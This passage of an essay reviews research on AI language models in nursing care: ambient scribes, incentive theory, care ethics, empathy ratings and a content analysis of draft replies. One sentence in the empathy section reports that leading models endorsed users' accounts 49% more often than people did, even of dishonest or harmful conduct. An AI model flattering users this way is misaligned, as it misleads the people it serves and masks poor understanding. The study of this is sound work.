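A model that only summarises a chart misses any care the chart leaves out. Even a model far more capable than Gemini 1.5 Pro would have this limit, although it might infer that something was missing and ask the nurse.

The argument is weaker for training. General-purpose models learn from textbooks and many other sources besides clinical notes, so a model can connect sleeping in a chair with heart failure even if no nurse ever recorded the connection. The risk is greater when developers train a model further on a hospital's own notes, because the model also learns what is normal to leave out. *An Evaluation Framework for Large Language Models in Clinical Nursing* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 42 evaluations published between 2023 and 2025. Only seven involved further training on specialised material, while 17 used an unmodified general model.

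Grading may do more harm. Accuracy was the most common measure in the review, appearing in 29 of the 42 studies, and researchers usually score it against a "gold standard" answer. Suppose that answer is a clinician's note that doesn't mention that the patient's husband had died. A model that mentions his death gains nothing and may lose marks for adding irrelevant material. Developers who then tune the model to score well will train it to leave the death out. The problem is smaller if the people who write the standard have watched the encounter or talked to the patient. Only one of the 42 studies featured a model designed to hold a conversation over several turns, so most gave the model little opportunity to do relational work.

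### Whether recorded conversations capture more

Ambient scribes may avoid some of these limits because they start from what people said, not from what somebody later typed. The best evidence comes from home care in the United States. Columbia Nursing reported in 2023 that researchers had recorded 126 encounters between nurses and 47 patients. They combined the recordings with the patients' records to predict who would need emergency or hospital care. Adding features of the conversation raised the model's F1 score by 26%, according to AMIA, the American Medical Informatics Association. The F1 score combines the share of high-risk patients a model finds with the share of its warnings that are correct. High-risk patients expressed more sadness and anxiety and had longer silences, which a typed note would rarely include.

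The size of the gain is doubtful, because only eight of the 47 patients went on to need emergency or hospital care. The best model separated high-risk from low-risk cases almost perfectly, which is suspicious in a sample this small. With several recordings per patient, a model can score well by recognising individuals if the same person's recordings appear in both the training and test sets. Still, the result fits the finding that many risk factors come up in conversation but are never recorded in the chart.

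In some places care is not documented at all, so even an imperfect AI scribe would capture more than is recorded now. An intensive care doctor quoted in *Clinician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes in the Intensive Care Unit* (2026) said that the handoff from the operating theatre "has no documentation currently" and that a scribe could help.

But a microphone picks up only part of the work. It misses the swollen ankle that a nurse sees and the question she decides not to ask. It also misses coordination that happens out of its range, such as on the way to a coffee break. A scribe then turns the conversation into a note, and if the note has the usual sections, it can leave out a remark about a chair that the microphone recorded. Speech recognition can add more gaps if it transcribes some patients less accurately than others, so *Decoding disparities* tested it separately on Black and White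 patients.

Patients may accept being recorded. In *Audio Recording Patient-Nurse Verbal Communications in Home Health Care Settings*, a pilot study, most participants were comfortable with it, and some forgot the device was there. But most had joined because they wanted to help others and were happy with their nurses, so patients in general may be less willing.

Nurses have a different reason to worry about full transcripts. The Iowa designers protected them from close scrutiny by leaving the activities vague, and a transcript removes that protection. A manager could use it to time every joke and reassurance and question which ones the patient needed. Hospitals that keep transcripts will need rules about who may read them and for what purpose.

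## Theory: why unmeasured work is dropped, and whether good outcomes can replace it

Nurses kept comforting patients for decades while hospitals threw away the nurses' notes, so work does not disappear just because it goes unrecorded. Economists have a theory of when such work does disappear, based on what employers and buyers reward. Whether patients lose anything is a separate, ethical question. If software leaves them just as healthy and feeling just as well looked after, it isn't obvious what they have lost.

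### The multitask model

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied an employer who wants a worker to do several things but can measure only some of them. They began with a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to drill the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed how the critics could be right even if the tests are accurate and teachers respond strongly to pay.

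In the simplest version, a worker splits effort between a measured task and an unmeasured one. The employer sees a noisy result from the first and nothing from the second. Pay consists of a fixed wage plus a bonus, which is a rate, α, multiplied by the measured result. The worker chooses whatever effort leaves them best off, counting how tiring the work is, and dislikes pay that varies with luck. The employer looks for the α that makes the two of them best off in total. When the best arrangement includes some of each task, that rate is:

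α = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) ÷ (1 + rσ² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, respectively. C₁₂ is how much harder each task gets as the worker does more of the other, while C₁₁ and C₂₂ are how quickly each task gets harder as the worker does more of it. r is the worker's dislike of risk, and σ² is the noise in the measurement.

The first bracket matters most here. If the tasks compete for the same time, C₁₂ is positive, and the bonus for the measured task should shrink as the unmeasured task becomes more valuable. The bonus can fall to zero even though the employer wants that measured task done. If doing one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative, and a bonus for one encourages work on both.

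Holmstrom and Milgrom also proved that the best contract can be a fixed wage with no bonus, even for a worker who doesn't mind risk. Their example is a builder who renovates a house. The owner can easily check whether the builder finishes on time, but can't measure courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. The proof assumes that the builder finds an hour of work equally burdensome however it is spent, that the builder is willing to work a certain number of hours without a bonus, and that the job is worthless if the unmeasured part is missing altogether.

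Suppose a nurse will happily work eight hours a day, and the value of her day is her hours on messages multiplied by her hours of listening. On a fixed wage she doesn't mind how she divides the time, so the clinic can ask for four hours of each, for a value of 16. If the clinic adds even a tiny bonus per message, she earns less for each hour she spends listening. She then spends all eight hours on messages, and the value of her day is eight times zero, which is zero.

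Real nurses are much less responsive than this. Most earn a salary, many would listen anyway, and a prompt refill has some value even if nobody listens. But a nurse can face the same trade-off without a bonus if her manager praises quick replies and questions slow ones. The effect also depends on the part of the work. In the invented example, the nurse noticed the remark about the chair because she read the message carefully, which was also part of replying to it. But the phone call took time from other messages, so a target for closing messages would discourage it.

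The problem is related to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being useful once people aim for it. But here the measure can stay perfectly accurate for the task it covers.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's own evidence is about how firms set pay, not about patients. Fast-food franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales revenue after royalties, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentives. The theory predicts this if a company worries that managers would chase sales and neglect the restaurant's long-term value.

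Some evidence from health care fits the model. *Using Patient‐Reported Information to Improve Clinical Practice* concluded that strong financial incentives for clinical outcomes risk undermining parts of the patient–clinician relationship that patients value. It also concluded that measures of patients' experience could have more influence if the payments tied to them were substantial compared with those for clinical outcomes, and clinicians had help responding to the feedback. Few payment schemes had tried this, so the evidence is thin.

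### Splitting the job between a nurse and a model

Holmstrom and Milgrom also asked how an employer should divide many small tasks between two workers. They found that one worker should get the tasks that are easiest to measure, with strong incentives, and the other should get the rest. This holds even if the two are equally able, because a worker with both kinds of task would be drawn away from the unmeasured ones by the incentives on the measured ones.

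This is a decent argument for automation. A clinic could let software handle routine refills and pay a nurse a salary to phone patients, with no message target to distract her. But this works only if the two tasks can be fully separated. The nurse in the invented example knew to phone because she had read the refill request. If a model closes the request, she will phone only if the model flags the remark about the chair or somebody else tells her about it.

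Automation also moves the incentive problem to the company that makes the software, whose developers have limited time and must decide what to improve. Wang, in *From “Pain Points” to Platforms*, interviewed 25 developers in China's AI mental-health industry. They had turned distress into measurable "pain points", and their idea of success had shifted towards retention, meaning whether users keep coming back. Retention is a poor measure of whether a mental-health app helps. Users may return because it helps them, but they may also leave because they have recovered or found a friend to talk to.

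### When a contract can't specify quality

Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny analysed outsourcing in *The Proper Scope of Government* (1997), with prisons as their main example. They assumed that a government can't specify every aspect of quality in a contract. Whoever runs a prison can look for ways to improve it and for ways to cut costs, some of which lower quality. A private contractor keeps the savings without bearing the harm to quality, so it cuts too much. A public manager gains less from cutting costs, but also less from improving the prison.

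In this model the contractor always costs less, but its service is not always worse, because a contractor can negotiate a higher price for a better service and so may improve it more than a public manager would. The case for outsourcing is weak where cost cutting does serious damage that the contract doesn't cover. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny thought this was true of prisons, where a contractor might save money by hiring less qualified guards, but not of rubbish collection.

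A clinic that buys automated follow-up calls is in a similar position. It can specify the number of calls, the hours of service and an error rate, but the vendor could still save money by switching to a smaller model, ending calls sooner or storing less of each patient's history. However, a clinic can record every call and check a sample, which is harder to do with events in a prison corridor. It can also change vendors. The more of the quality a buyer can inspect after signing, and the more easily it can leave, the less the contract argument applies.

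### A purchase with invented numbers

Suppose a clinic must choose between a nurse and a model to answer its portal messages, and that every benefit and cost could be expressed in the same unit. All the numbers are invented.

| Option | Measured value | Unmeasured value | Cost | What the buyer sees | Full total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 10 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| Model | 10 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
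| Model, with a nurse checking | 10 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 8 |

The buyer compares 4 with 6 and picks the model, although the nurse is worth more overall. The measurements are correct, but the choice is wrong because the nurse's lead in unmeasured value, which is 3, is larger than the model's cost advantage, which is 2. To choose correctly, the clinic would only need to know whether the nurse's lead in unmeasured value is larger than 2, not the exact unmeasured value of either option.

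The conclusion reverses if the model's unmeasured value is more than 2. For example, a model that spots signs of worsening heart failure in every message might have an unmeasured value of 3, for a total of 9. A buyer who ignores unmeasured value might also underrate the model compared with the nurse, by overlooking the benefit of a model that patients can reach at three in the morning or the harm done when a hurried nurse reassures someone who is seriously ill.

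The saving could also change the answer. The model's total of 7 assumes that the clinic keeps the 2 it saves. If the clinic spends it on nurse time instead, the total is 5 plus the value of that time, so the model has the higher total if the time is worth more than 3. The nurse in the table produces 14 for a cost of 6, or about 4.7 for every 2 spent, but most of that came from routine replies, which the model now writes. If her extra time produced only unmeasured value, at the old rate, it would be worth about 1.3. To do better, the clinic would have to find more valuable work for her, such as phoning the patients whose messages the model flagged as worrying.

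In the third row, a nurse checks the model's replies at a cost of 1 and recovers 2 of the lost value. This arrangement is as good as the nurse alone, but the buyer sees only the cost of the check and would save money by dropping it. A clinic could therefore start with careful supervision and gradually lose it, because each reduction would look like an improvement.

### Buyers who know and still don't pay

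The multitask model assumes that the employer wants the unmeasured work. Dillard-Wright and Smith, in *An Ethics of Artificial Intelligence for Nursing*, offer a less charitable explanation. They draw on feminist political economists, who argue that economies depend on care work, much of it unpaid and done by women, while treating it as worth little. On this view, health care treats nursing as a cost to keep down. For example, a manager might buy software that assigns nurses to shifts because there are too few nurses or because the wage bill is too high, and these problems call for different solutions.

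If they are right, a hospital could measure the nurse's extra 4 precisely and still buy the model, because the patient gets the benefit and the hospital pays the cost. Better measurement should therefore change what buyers choose if they simply lacked information, but it will do little if they never had a reason to pay. The Iowa classification of nursing work fits either explanation, since managers could use it to pay for the work or to reassign it. A buyer probably needs both a measure and a reason to act on it.

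### Comfort and care

The purchasing example assumes that a model could supply unmeasured value, at least in principle. Some ethicists deny this. The political theorist Joan Tronto described care as a practice with four elements, which Kimani applies to nursing. Attentiveness is recognising someone's need, responsibility is taking on the obligation to meet it, competence is meeting it well, and responsiveness is staying answerable to the person as their circumstances change. *What constitutes good care in the context of depopulating rural Korea?* includes a fifth element, trust or "caring with", and reports that village care managers in a digital care pilot described good care in similar terms without being asked to follow the theory.

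The nurse in the invented example showed all four original elements when she noticed the chair, took it on herself to phone, booked the right checks and listened to what the woman told her. In Kimani's own example, a student too anxious to sleep turns at midnight to the university's chatbot. The chatbot gives an empathetic reply, and the student calms down enough to sleep. Kimani accepts that the relief is real and calls it engineered comfort, the feeling that engineered care produces. The chatbot has done something like noticing and responding, but nobody has judged how serious the distress is or taken on an obligation to find out whether it comes back.

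Kimani objects when an institution treats comfort from a machine as proof that it has provided care, not to the comfort itself because a machine produced it. For example, a university might buy the chatbot because of its satisfaction scores but offer no reliable route to a counsellor.

Vendors answer that a human stays in charge. Hippocratic AI, which sells automated nursing calls, describes a system in which a nurse chooses the patient, starts the call and reviews the result, while the model talks to the patient. Kimani replies that a review is useful only if the nurse has the time, information and authority to act on it. The developers also describe software that automatically selects which facts from earlier calls to keep, so a nurse might not realise that something is missing from the history. If the patient then comes to harm, the nurse may take the blame for a system she didn't choose,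 a position that the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". Kimani adds that nurses who hand over these conversations get less practice at the judgement they need to supervise them.

Many human arrangements also fail her test. Julie Carman, the injured cyclist in Allen's lecture, said that everyone was kind to her and no one did anything. A call-centre worker who reads from a script and can't book a visit also offers comfort without responsibility. Conversely, a clinic could pass the test with automated calls if it named a nurse for each patient and gave that nurse time to follow up. So the test is a reason to ask who is responsible for the patients the software calls, but it isn't in itself a reason to prefer a human caller.

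### Relationship goods

Showing that the human voice matters requires a stronger argument, which Kimani finds in the work of Alan Cribb and Vikki Entwistle. They argue that relationship goods, such as recognition, trust, mutuality and being cared for, exist only within relationships and are more than the feelings that relationships produce. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Relationship Goods* (2018) uses a similar definition and says that such goods have constitutive value, meaning that they are valuable in themselves and not only for what they lead to. For example, a visit from a friend might lower a patient's blood pressure, and a pill could do the same, but the pill wouldn't replace the visit.

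The encyclopedia's entry separates material care, which robots can conceivably provide, from relationship goods such as companionship, affection and sympathy. According to the entry, it is plausible that no robot can offer genuine companionship, because this requires access to another mind, except perhaps if true artificial intelligence arrives. The entry also treats many one-off dealings, such as those with a clerk, as too anonymous to count as personal relationships. A patient who books a blood test through software instead of a receptionist they have never met may therefore lose no relationship good, but the woman whose nurse has known her for years has more to lose.

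It clearly matters who does the work in advance care planning, in which people record what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide. Sim and Choo (2026), in *Redistributing Voice and Responsibility*, describe prototype AI agents that would represent a person's wishes. People who tried them asked whether the agent would make *their* decision or the right decision. A test of accuracy would miss this distinction, because a good decision may not be the one the person would have made. Sim and Choo conclude that relational labour is part of care, not an inefficiency to remove. But they also think an agent with clear limits could relieve relatives of some of the burden of guessing what the patient wanted.

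As Kimani explains, however, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh argued in *Moral Appearances* (2010) that human moral life depends on how others' emotions appear to us, because nobody has direct access to another person's inner states. A patient can't verify that a nurse feels concern, so one could argue that a system that convincingly appears to care, and that patients willingly return to, has already provided what matters.

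Kimani answers that her case doesn't depend on hidden feelings, because anybody can check who has taken responsibility for the patient. This deals with the objection but narrows her conclusion to the claim that somebody must be responsible. It leaves open whether that person has to hold the conversation. To show that they do, she must also assume that the relationship has value of its own, which Coeckelbergh's readers have no obvious reason to accept.

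### Where nobody else is listening

These arguments usually compare a machine with an attentive human. *I Really Feel Heard by AI* (Zhan, 2026) describes a case where no such person was available. Lily, a 24-year-old Chinese woman, finished a master's degree in London, couldn't find work and moved back in with her parents in southern China. Her boyfriend of many years then left her, and her parents told her the break-up was her fault, so she hid her grief. She shared a bedroom with her younger sister, and once her sister was asleep she talked to ChatGPT or DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot. She described the AI as "a blanket woven from words" and often fell asleep holding the phone.

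Zhan calls this use of a chatbot a care-patch, a temporary support for someone who finds human listening scarce, slow to arrive or a burden to ask for. The last of these applied to Lily, who could have talked to Zhan, a close friend who had known her for six years. When Zhan asked why she hadn't, Lily said that Zhan was already the caregiver in her own family and she didn't want to add to that. The chatbot was useful to Lily partly because it involved no relationship, and she avoided companion apps because they seemed to expect one in return.

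This is one woman's experience, told by a friend, so it can't show how often chatbots help. The chatbot also had only Lily's side when it told her that the break-up wasn't her fault. Still, in *GPT-Powered Chatbot-Based Positive Psychology Intervention for Well-Being Among Parents of Children*, parents of autistic children also said that a chatbot comforted them when they had feelings they couldn't conveniently share with other people. The study had no comparison group, so it doesn't show that they would have felt worse without the chatbot.

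For people in this position, the right comparison is with no conversation at all. In the purchasing example, a clinic that can't hire a nurse should compare the model's total of 7 with zero. But having the model can become a reason not to fix the shortage of human care. Zhan sees the popularity of AI listening as a sign that people have fewer chances to be heard, and wants societies to restore them.

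Chatbots could even make human listening scarcer. *Painful conversations* examines a campaign that offered a chatbot to people with opioid addiction. About 65% of the first users were supporting somebody else, so the organisers built a second version for supporters. The website then directed both groups to chatbots when they might have talked to each other. This worry is reasonable, but the article infers it from the site's design and doesn't measure whether the chatbots replaced human conversations. Some supporters may have used the chatbot to rehearse a conversation they later had.

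### Part of the good, or a means to it

Much of the ethical disagreement is about whether the relationship is part of what makes care good or only a way of producing health and comfort. Suppose the woman with heart failure gets an automated call that is as kind and thorough as the nurse's would have been. A nurse she never meets checks the results, and the woman's health turns out the same. She has lost something only if the relationship is part of what makes care good, and in that case she has lost it even if she never finds out that the caller was software.

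No trial can settle this, because a trial can only compare outcomes, and in the example they are equal. The general philosophical debate doesn't settle it either. Hedonists hold that only pleasure is good in itself, so for them the relationship can only be good as a means. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value*, most philosophers who have written on the question reject hedonism. But someone can reject hedonism and still doubt that a short phone call from a clinic is good in itself.

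Trials can measure how well the relationship works as a means to better health. *The Influence of the Patient-Clinician Relationship on Healthcare Outcomes* pooled 13 randomised trials in which researchers deliberately changed how clinicians related to adult patients. Health improved by 0.11 standard deviations on average, which would move a typical patient from the 50th percentile of the comparison group to about the 54th. The effect is small, and individual trials ranged from slight harm to a fairly large benefit. The review excluded mental health visits and trials in which one group got longer appointments, so it doesn't capture what extra time might do. It also compared better human relationships with worse ones, so it doesn't measure the effect of having no relationship at all.

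Anyone who values the relationship only for its effect on physical health should therefore be fairly open to replacing it, provided that the software does the noticing and following up at least as well. They would still have a practical reason to keep a clinician involved. *How digital health tools shape emotional support experiences in cardiovascular care*, a review of studies of heart patients, found that patients saw digital tools as extensions of their clinicians, not substitutes. It linked trust and reassurance to patients' belief that a clinician was accountable. If that is right, patients would lose some of the comfort once they realised that no clinician was.

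People who think the relationship is good in itself don't have to reject the model either, because faster treatment may be worth more. In the purchasing example, suppose 1 of the nurse's 4 units of unmeasured value is the relationship, and the other 3 come from noticing, reassuring and following up. A model that did those three things as well as the nurse would score 3 and be the better buy. If the relationship accounts for 3 of the 4 units, the model would have to do those three things more than twice as well as the nurse to be as good a buy.

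## Comparisons of replies written by clinicians and by models

If a clinic lets a model answer its portal messages, how much it loses depends partly on how the model's replies differ from a nurse's. Researchers have compared such replies in two ways. In rating studies, people score how empathetic, useful or trustworthy a reply seems. In content studies, researchers record what the reply contains, such as a question about a symptom or an explanation of a test result. Models usually get higher empathy ratings than clinicians. They do less well in content studies, mainly because they often answer a patient without first asking anything.

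### Empathy ratings since 2023

Ayers and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known rating study, which is now mostly of historical interest. They took 195 medical questions that doctors had answered on a public Reddit forum, put them to ChatGPT, and had health professionals rate both sets of answers without knowing who wrote which. Richter and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, report that the raters judged 45.1% of ChatGPT's answers empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the doctors', and preferred ChatGPT's answer in 78.6% of evaluations.

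The doctors were answering anonymous strangers on a forum, so this was a poor test of how they write to their own patients. *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* (2026) points out that ChatGPT's answers were also much longer. *Empathy AI in healthcare* found that longer replies got higher ratings for compassion. *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages* (2024) found that satisfaction was linked to the length of clinicians' replies but not to the length of the AI's, so readers may dislike very short replies more than they like long ones. Some of ChatGPT's lead may therefore come from doctors having less time to write. Patients still benefit from the longer replies, but a clinic could get some of the same benefit by giving its staff more time.

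Later studies mostly agree with Ayers. Howick (2025), in *AI is beating doctors at empathy*, describes a review in which raters found the AI more empathetic in 13 of 15 comparisons. Richter and colleagues pooled four studies and found a difference of about one standard deviation, which would move a typical reply from the 50th percentile to about the 85th. The estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range from 0.44 to 1.60 standard deviations. Results for patient satisfaction were mixed, and no study directly assessed long-term trust. In *User evaluation of AI- and human-generated responses in digital health communication* (2026), most participants again tended to rate the model's replies as more empathetic than the human ones.

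Some studies found no empathy advantage for the model, including one that tested the much newer GPT-5. *Patients Prefer Human Empathy, but Not Always Human Wording* asked 129 people to rate discharge texts from emergency eye care, and they gave the clinicians' text 4.30 out of 5 for empathy and GPT-5's text 3.97. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* (2026), 30 health professionals rated explanations of end-of-life care in an intensive care unit. When doctors and the AI each wrote alone, about 43% of their texts scored at least 4 out of 5 for empathy. When doctors revised the AI's drafts, 85% did. The model's advantage therefore varies, and it may depend on how much care the human writers took.

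Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, looked at which features of the wording might explain the ratings. They recruited 1,454 American adults online, each of whom read one of 65 questions from Ayers's study and one answer, while imagining they had asked the question. Participants rated ChatGPT's answers 3.25 out of 5 for empathy on average, and the doctors' 2.60. Eleven research assistants, who didn't know that a chatbot had written any of the answers, then coded the wording. They found more validation of feelings, reassurance, encouragement to follow up and collaborative language in ChatGPT's answers. The largest difference was in how hurried the writer seemed, with the doctors scoring 2.42 and ChatGPT 1.11 on a scale from 1 to 3.

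One of the published pairs suggests what this coding can miss. A 28-year-old was waiting to find out whether they had a narrowed aorta (the main artery from the heart) and had read that people who don't get treatment as infants live to 35 on average. The doctor explained that the figure described people who never get treated, and that the writer probably hadn't developed the complications that kill those people. ChatGPT said the anxiety was understandable, described the condition and its surgery, and suggested a mental health professional. It didn't mention the figure that had frightened the writer. This is only one pair, and in others the doctor may have missed the point.

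Ruben and colleagues also left out any answer that asked for more information, because it implied that the conversation would continue. Such answers appeared in only 12 of Ayers's 195 cases, so leaving them out can hardly have changed the averages. But the study therefore has no evidence on how people rate a reply that asks a question.

### Authorship and disclosure

A model's draft normally reaches the patient under a clinician's name, so it matters whether people react to the words or to the supposed author. Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) tested this at Duke University's health system in late 2023, in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*. They invited 2,511 members of a patient advisory committee, and 1,455 responded. They sent each member three invented exchanges, about a routine refill, a side effect and a possible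 cancer on a scan. Either doctors wrote the reply, or GPT-3.5 wrote it and doctors lightly corrected it. Regardless of who wrote it, the researchers told readers that a human had written it, that AI had written it, or nothing about its author.

On a 5-point scale, the AI's replies scored 0.30 points higher than the doctors' for satisfaction, 0.28 higher for usefulness and 0.43 higher for how cared for the reader felt. Telling people that AI had written a reply lowered satisfaction by 0.13 points compared with telling them that a human had. Overall, 85.0% of people were satisfied with the AI's replies and 75.6% with the doctors'.

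The label had the same effect whoever had really written the reply, so the two effects can simply be added. An AI reply honestly labelled as AI should score about 0.17 points higher for satisfaction than a doctor's reply honestly labelled as a doctor's. Ruben and colleagues found the same order with larger gaps:

| Who wrote the answer | Readers told "doctor" | Readers told "chatbot" |
|---|---|---|
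| ChatGPT | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| Doctor | 2.58 | 2.33 |

*Mean empathy rating out of 5.*

The Duke experiment had many respondents but compared only three pairs of replies, one human and one AI reply on each of three topics. The AI replies tended to be longer and more detailed. Adding respondents would not make those pairs more typical of what doctors or models write. The respondents were also older and better educated than the committee members who didn't reply. They were reacting to a fictional doctor, whereas a patient who has known her nurse for years might care more about who wrote the message.

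The evidence that the label has an effect is stronger than the evidence for the exact size of that effect. *Calibrating trust* cites nine studies with 6,282 participants, in which people found identical AI replies more empathetic and supportive if they believed a human had written them. Since the words were the same, readers must have been responding to a belief about the sender, perhaps that somebody had paid attention to them. The studies covered emotional support rather than medical care, and Cavalier and colleagues expect patients to care less about who wrote a reply as they get used to AI.

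These results give clinics an incentive to use the model without mentioning it, because that would get them the highest scores. Cavalier and colleagues argue that patients have a right to know where information about their care comes from, and that the small drop in satisfaction from disclosure doesn't outweigh that right. They also asked which of five disclosures people liked best. The most popular, with 33% of first choices, stated that "Dr. T." had written the message with the support of automated tools. That wording would be accurate if the doctor had reworked a draft, but misleading if the doctor had only skimmed it before sending it.

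### What an empathy score measures

Most of these studies measured empathy by asking a stranger to score one piece of text. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (2025), a review and meta-analysis, reports that the studies it covered mostly used a single rating scale and that every comparison was in writing. Even where researchers converted the text to audio for patients, the people rating empathy read a transcript. Howick describes the raters in the 15 comparisons as using validated tools, but *Calibrating trust* describes the measures as largely unvalidated, which fits the review's account better. The wider literature also tends to focus on outputs. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* (Wang, RW and colleagues, 2026) found that 85 of 286 studies involved people only to rate a chatbot's answers or supply material for comparison,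 and another 52 involved no people.

Simonsen and Assing Hvidt (2026), in *Digital health communication beyond computations*, object to the whole approach, arguing that studies such as Ayers's treat empathy as a measurable output when it is a process between particular people in a particular setting. They draw on fieldwork in Danish general practices and a nursing home, where they watched a nurse read a doctor's message and a doctor write to a patient. A clinician writing a reply may draw on memories of the patient's earlier symptoms and on the clinic's rules and routines. A rater who sees only the finished text can't tell whether the clinician used any of this.

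Some researchers conclude that using language models to optimise empathy is "antithetical" to empathy as people practise it. *The Fundamental Fallacy of “Empathic AI”* argues that chatbots are not empathetic at all, regardless of how raters judged their replies.

The best reply is that this holds software to a higher standard than medicine holds doctors. *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* explains that health care usually defines empathy as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding, which doesn't require the clinician to share them. A model could plausibly meet that definition. The comparison is also fair, because it put the doctors' replies through the same crude test. When a portal message is a patient's only contact with the clinic that week, the text is most of what the patient receives.

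This argument succeeds against the claim that only a being with feelings can be empathetic in the medical sense, but it is a weaker defense of the scores. The medical definition requires both understanding the patient and communicating that understanding. A stranger reading one reply can judge the communication but has little way to check whether the understanding is correct. The patient who wrote the message could check, but the raters were usually other people. Raters may also mistake agreement for understanding. Quartz (2026) reports research by Myra Cheng at Stanford in which 11 leading models backed what users had told them 49% more often than people did, even when users described something dishonest or harmful.

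One difficulty with Simonsen and Assing Hvidt's position is that if empathy can't be measured at all, nobody can show that patients get less of it from a model. A more useful version of their argument is that researchers should study whole exchanges. Hazel, Brandt and colleagues (2026) do this in *Empathy as interactional accomplishment in clinical interactions with a conversational agent*, which treats empathy as something that happens between the two sides of a conversation. Researchers could also record what a reply does instead of asking whether it is empathetic.

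### How the Dartmouth study measured content

Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, did this with messages from a rural US health system. They started from 146,000 exchanges between patients and primary care staff. To decide what a good reply contains, they interviewed two doctors and nine nurses, then labelled the sentences in real replies and grouped the labels into eight themes:

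- empathy, which includes thanking or encouraging the patient
- questions about symptoms
- questions about medication
- medical assessment, such as explaining a test result
- medical planning, such as ordering a test or recommending a treatment
- logistics, such as scheduling and billing
- care coordination, such as promising to get in touch after the results arrive
- contingency planning, meaning what to do if things get worse.

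Several of these themes overlap with relational work. The two kinds of question are a written form of listening, and the last two are about following up.

The researchers then built three datasets. The first has 300 real messages with the original replies, which 196 clinicians wrote. The second has 300 real messages with new replies by four paid nurses. The third has 100 partly synthetic messages, which the team could publish without exposing anyone's records, with replies by a paid doctor. The team asked the nurses and the doctor what they would include with unlimited time, and gave them a separate box for each theme.

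The team devised a score called edit-F1 to compare a model's draft with the clinician's reply. Suppose the woman with heart failure asks for her refill and mentions that she now sleeps in a chair. The nurse replies in four sentences. She thanks the woman, confirms the refill, asks how long she has been sleeping in the chair, and asks whether she gets breathless lying flat. The model drafts six sentences, which contain a thank-you, confirmation of the refill, the time the tablets will be ready, a reminder to take them in the morning, a recommendation of a cushion for her neck, and an invitation to ask further questions.

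A second model, which the team had trained as a judge, takes each of the nurse's sentences and looks for something in the draft that she wouldn't need to rewrite. It finds two matches, the thanks and the refill. The nurse would have to add her two questions and delete the four remaining sentences of the draft. The score combines precision, the share of the draft she keeps, with recall, the share of her own reply that the draft already contains:

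Precision = 2 ÷ 6 = 0.33

Recall = 2 ÷ 4 = 0.50

Edit-F1 = 2 × 0.33 × 0.50 ÷ (0.33 + 0.50) = 0.40

Seegmiller and colleagues interpret a score of 0.40 as a 40% reduction in editing. Under this score, a nurse might delete four sentences from a six-sentence draft and write two new ones, which makes six changes. The interpretation is correct if she would otherwise delete all six sentences and write four new ones, which makes ten changes. But a nurse with no draft would just write four sentences. The draft saves her time only if reading six sentences and deleting four is quicker than writing two. The study didn't measure editing time, so we don't know whether it is.

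The score also weights all sentences equally. If the six-sentence draft had asked both of the nurse's questions but left out the thanks and the refill, it would still have scored 0.40, though it would have been much more useful for finding out whether the woman's heart failure was getting worse. The team therefore also calculated a looser score for themes, which credits a draft for asking about symptoms even if its question differs from the nurse's.

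The best of the large commercial models tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.26 for content. Three clinicians answered the same 40 synthetic messages, and when the researchers treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another, it scored a similarly low 0.24. When one patient wrote about feeling weak, the first clinician asked where the weakness was and whether the patient had checked their blood pressure, while the second asked about fevers, weight loss and blood in the stool. Both lines of questioning seem reasonable, so one can't tell from a score of about 0.25 whether a draft is bad or is one that a competent colleague might have written.

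### How often clinicians and models asked questions

On average across the three datasets, clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while models with no special training or guidance did so in 2%. Empathy appeared in 85% of the clinicians' replies and 94% of the models'. Most models therefore expressed empathy and then answered without asking about symptoms. The models explained something medical in 89% of drafts and proposed a plan in 82%, far more often than the clinicians did.

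The average conceals very large differences between the datasets:

| Theme | Replies actually sent | Paid nurses | Paid doctor, synthetic messages | Average for clinicians | Unadapted models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 81% | 76% | 99% | 85% | 94% |
| Symptom questions | 5% | 23% | 79% | 36% | 2% |
| Medication questions | 2% | 9% | 79% | 30% | 5% |
| Medical assessment | 38% | 31% | 33% | 34% | 89% |
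| Medical planning | 27% | 24% | 5% | 19% | 82% |
| Logistics | 42% | 51% | 75% | 56% | 59% |
| Care coordination | 58% | 67% | 11% | 45% | 78% |
| Contingency planning | 3% | 7% | 56% | 22% | 18% |

In the replies that patients received, clinicians asked about symptoms only 5% of the time. The 36% figure for clinicians comes mostly from one doctor who answered synthetic messages as if time were unlimited, using a form that prompted for questions. The synthetic messages may also have invited more questions, since some were little more than a vague complaint. The gap between 36% and the models' 2% is therefore mainly a gap between models and a doctor working under ideal conditions. Models probably differ much less from ordinary practice, although their 2% is an average over all three datasets and so can't be compared exactly with the 5%.

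The figures for models come from three small models, each with about eight billion parameters, that a hospital can run on its own computers. The team used these because real messages contain private information, and tested the commercial models only on synthetic messages. A separate model sorted the sentences into themes and made some mistakes, especially with questions about medication.

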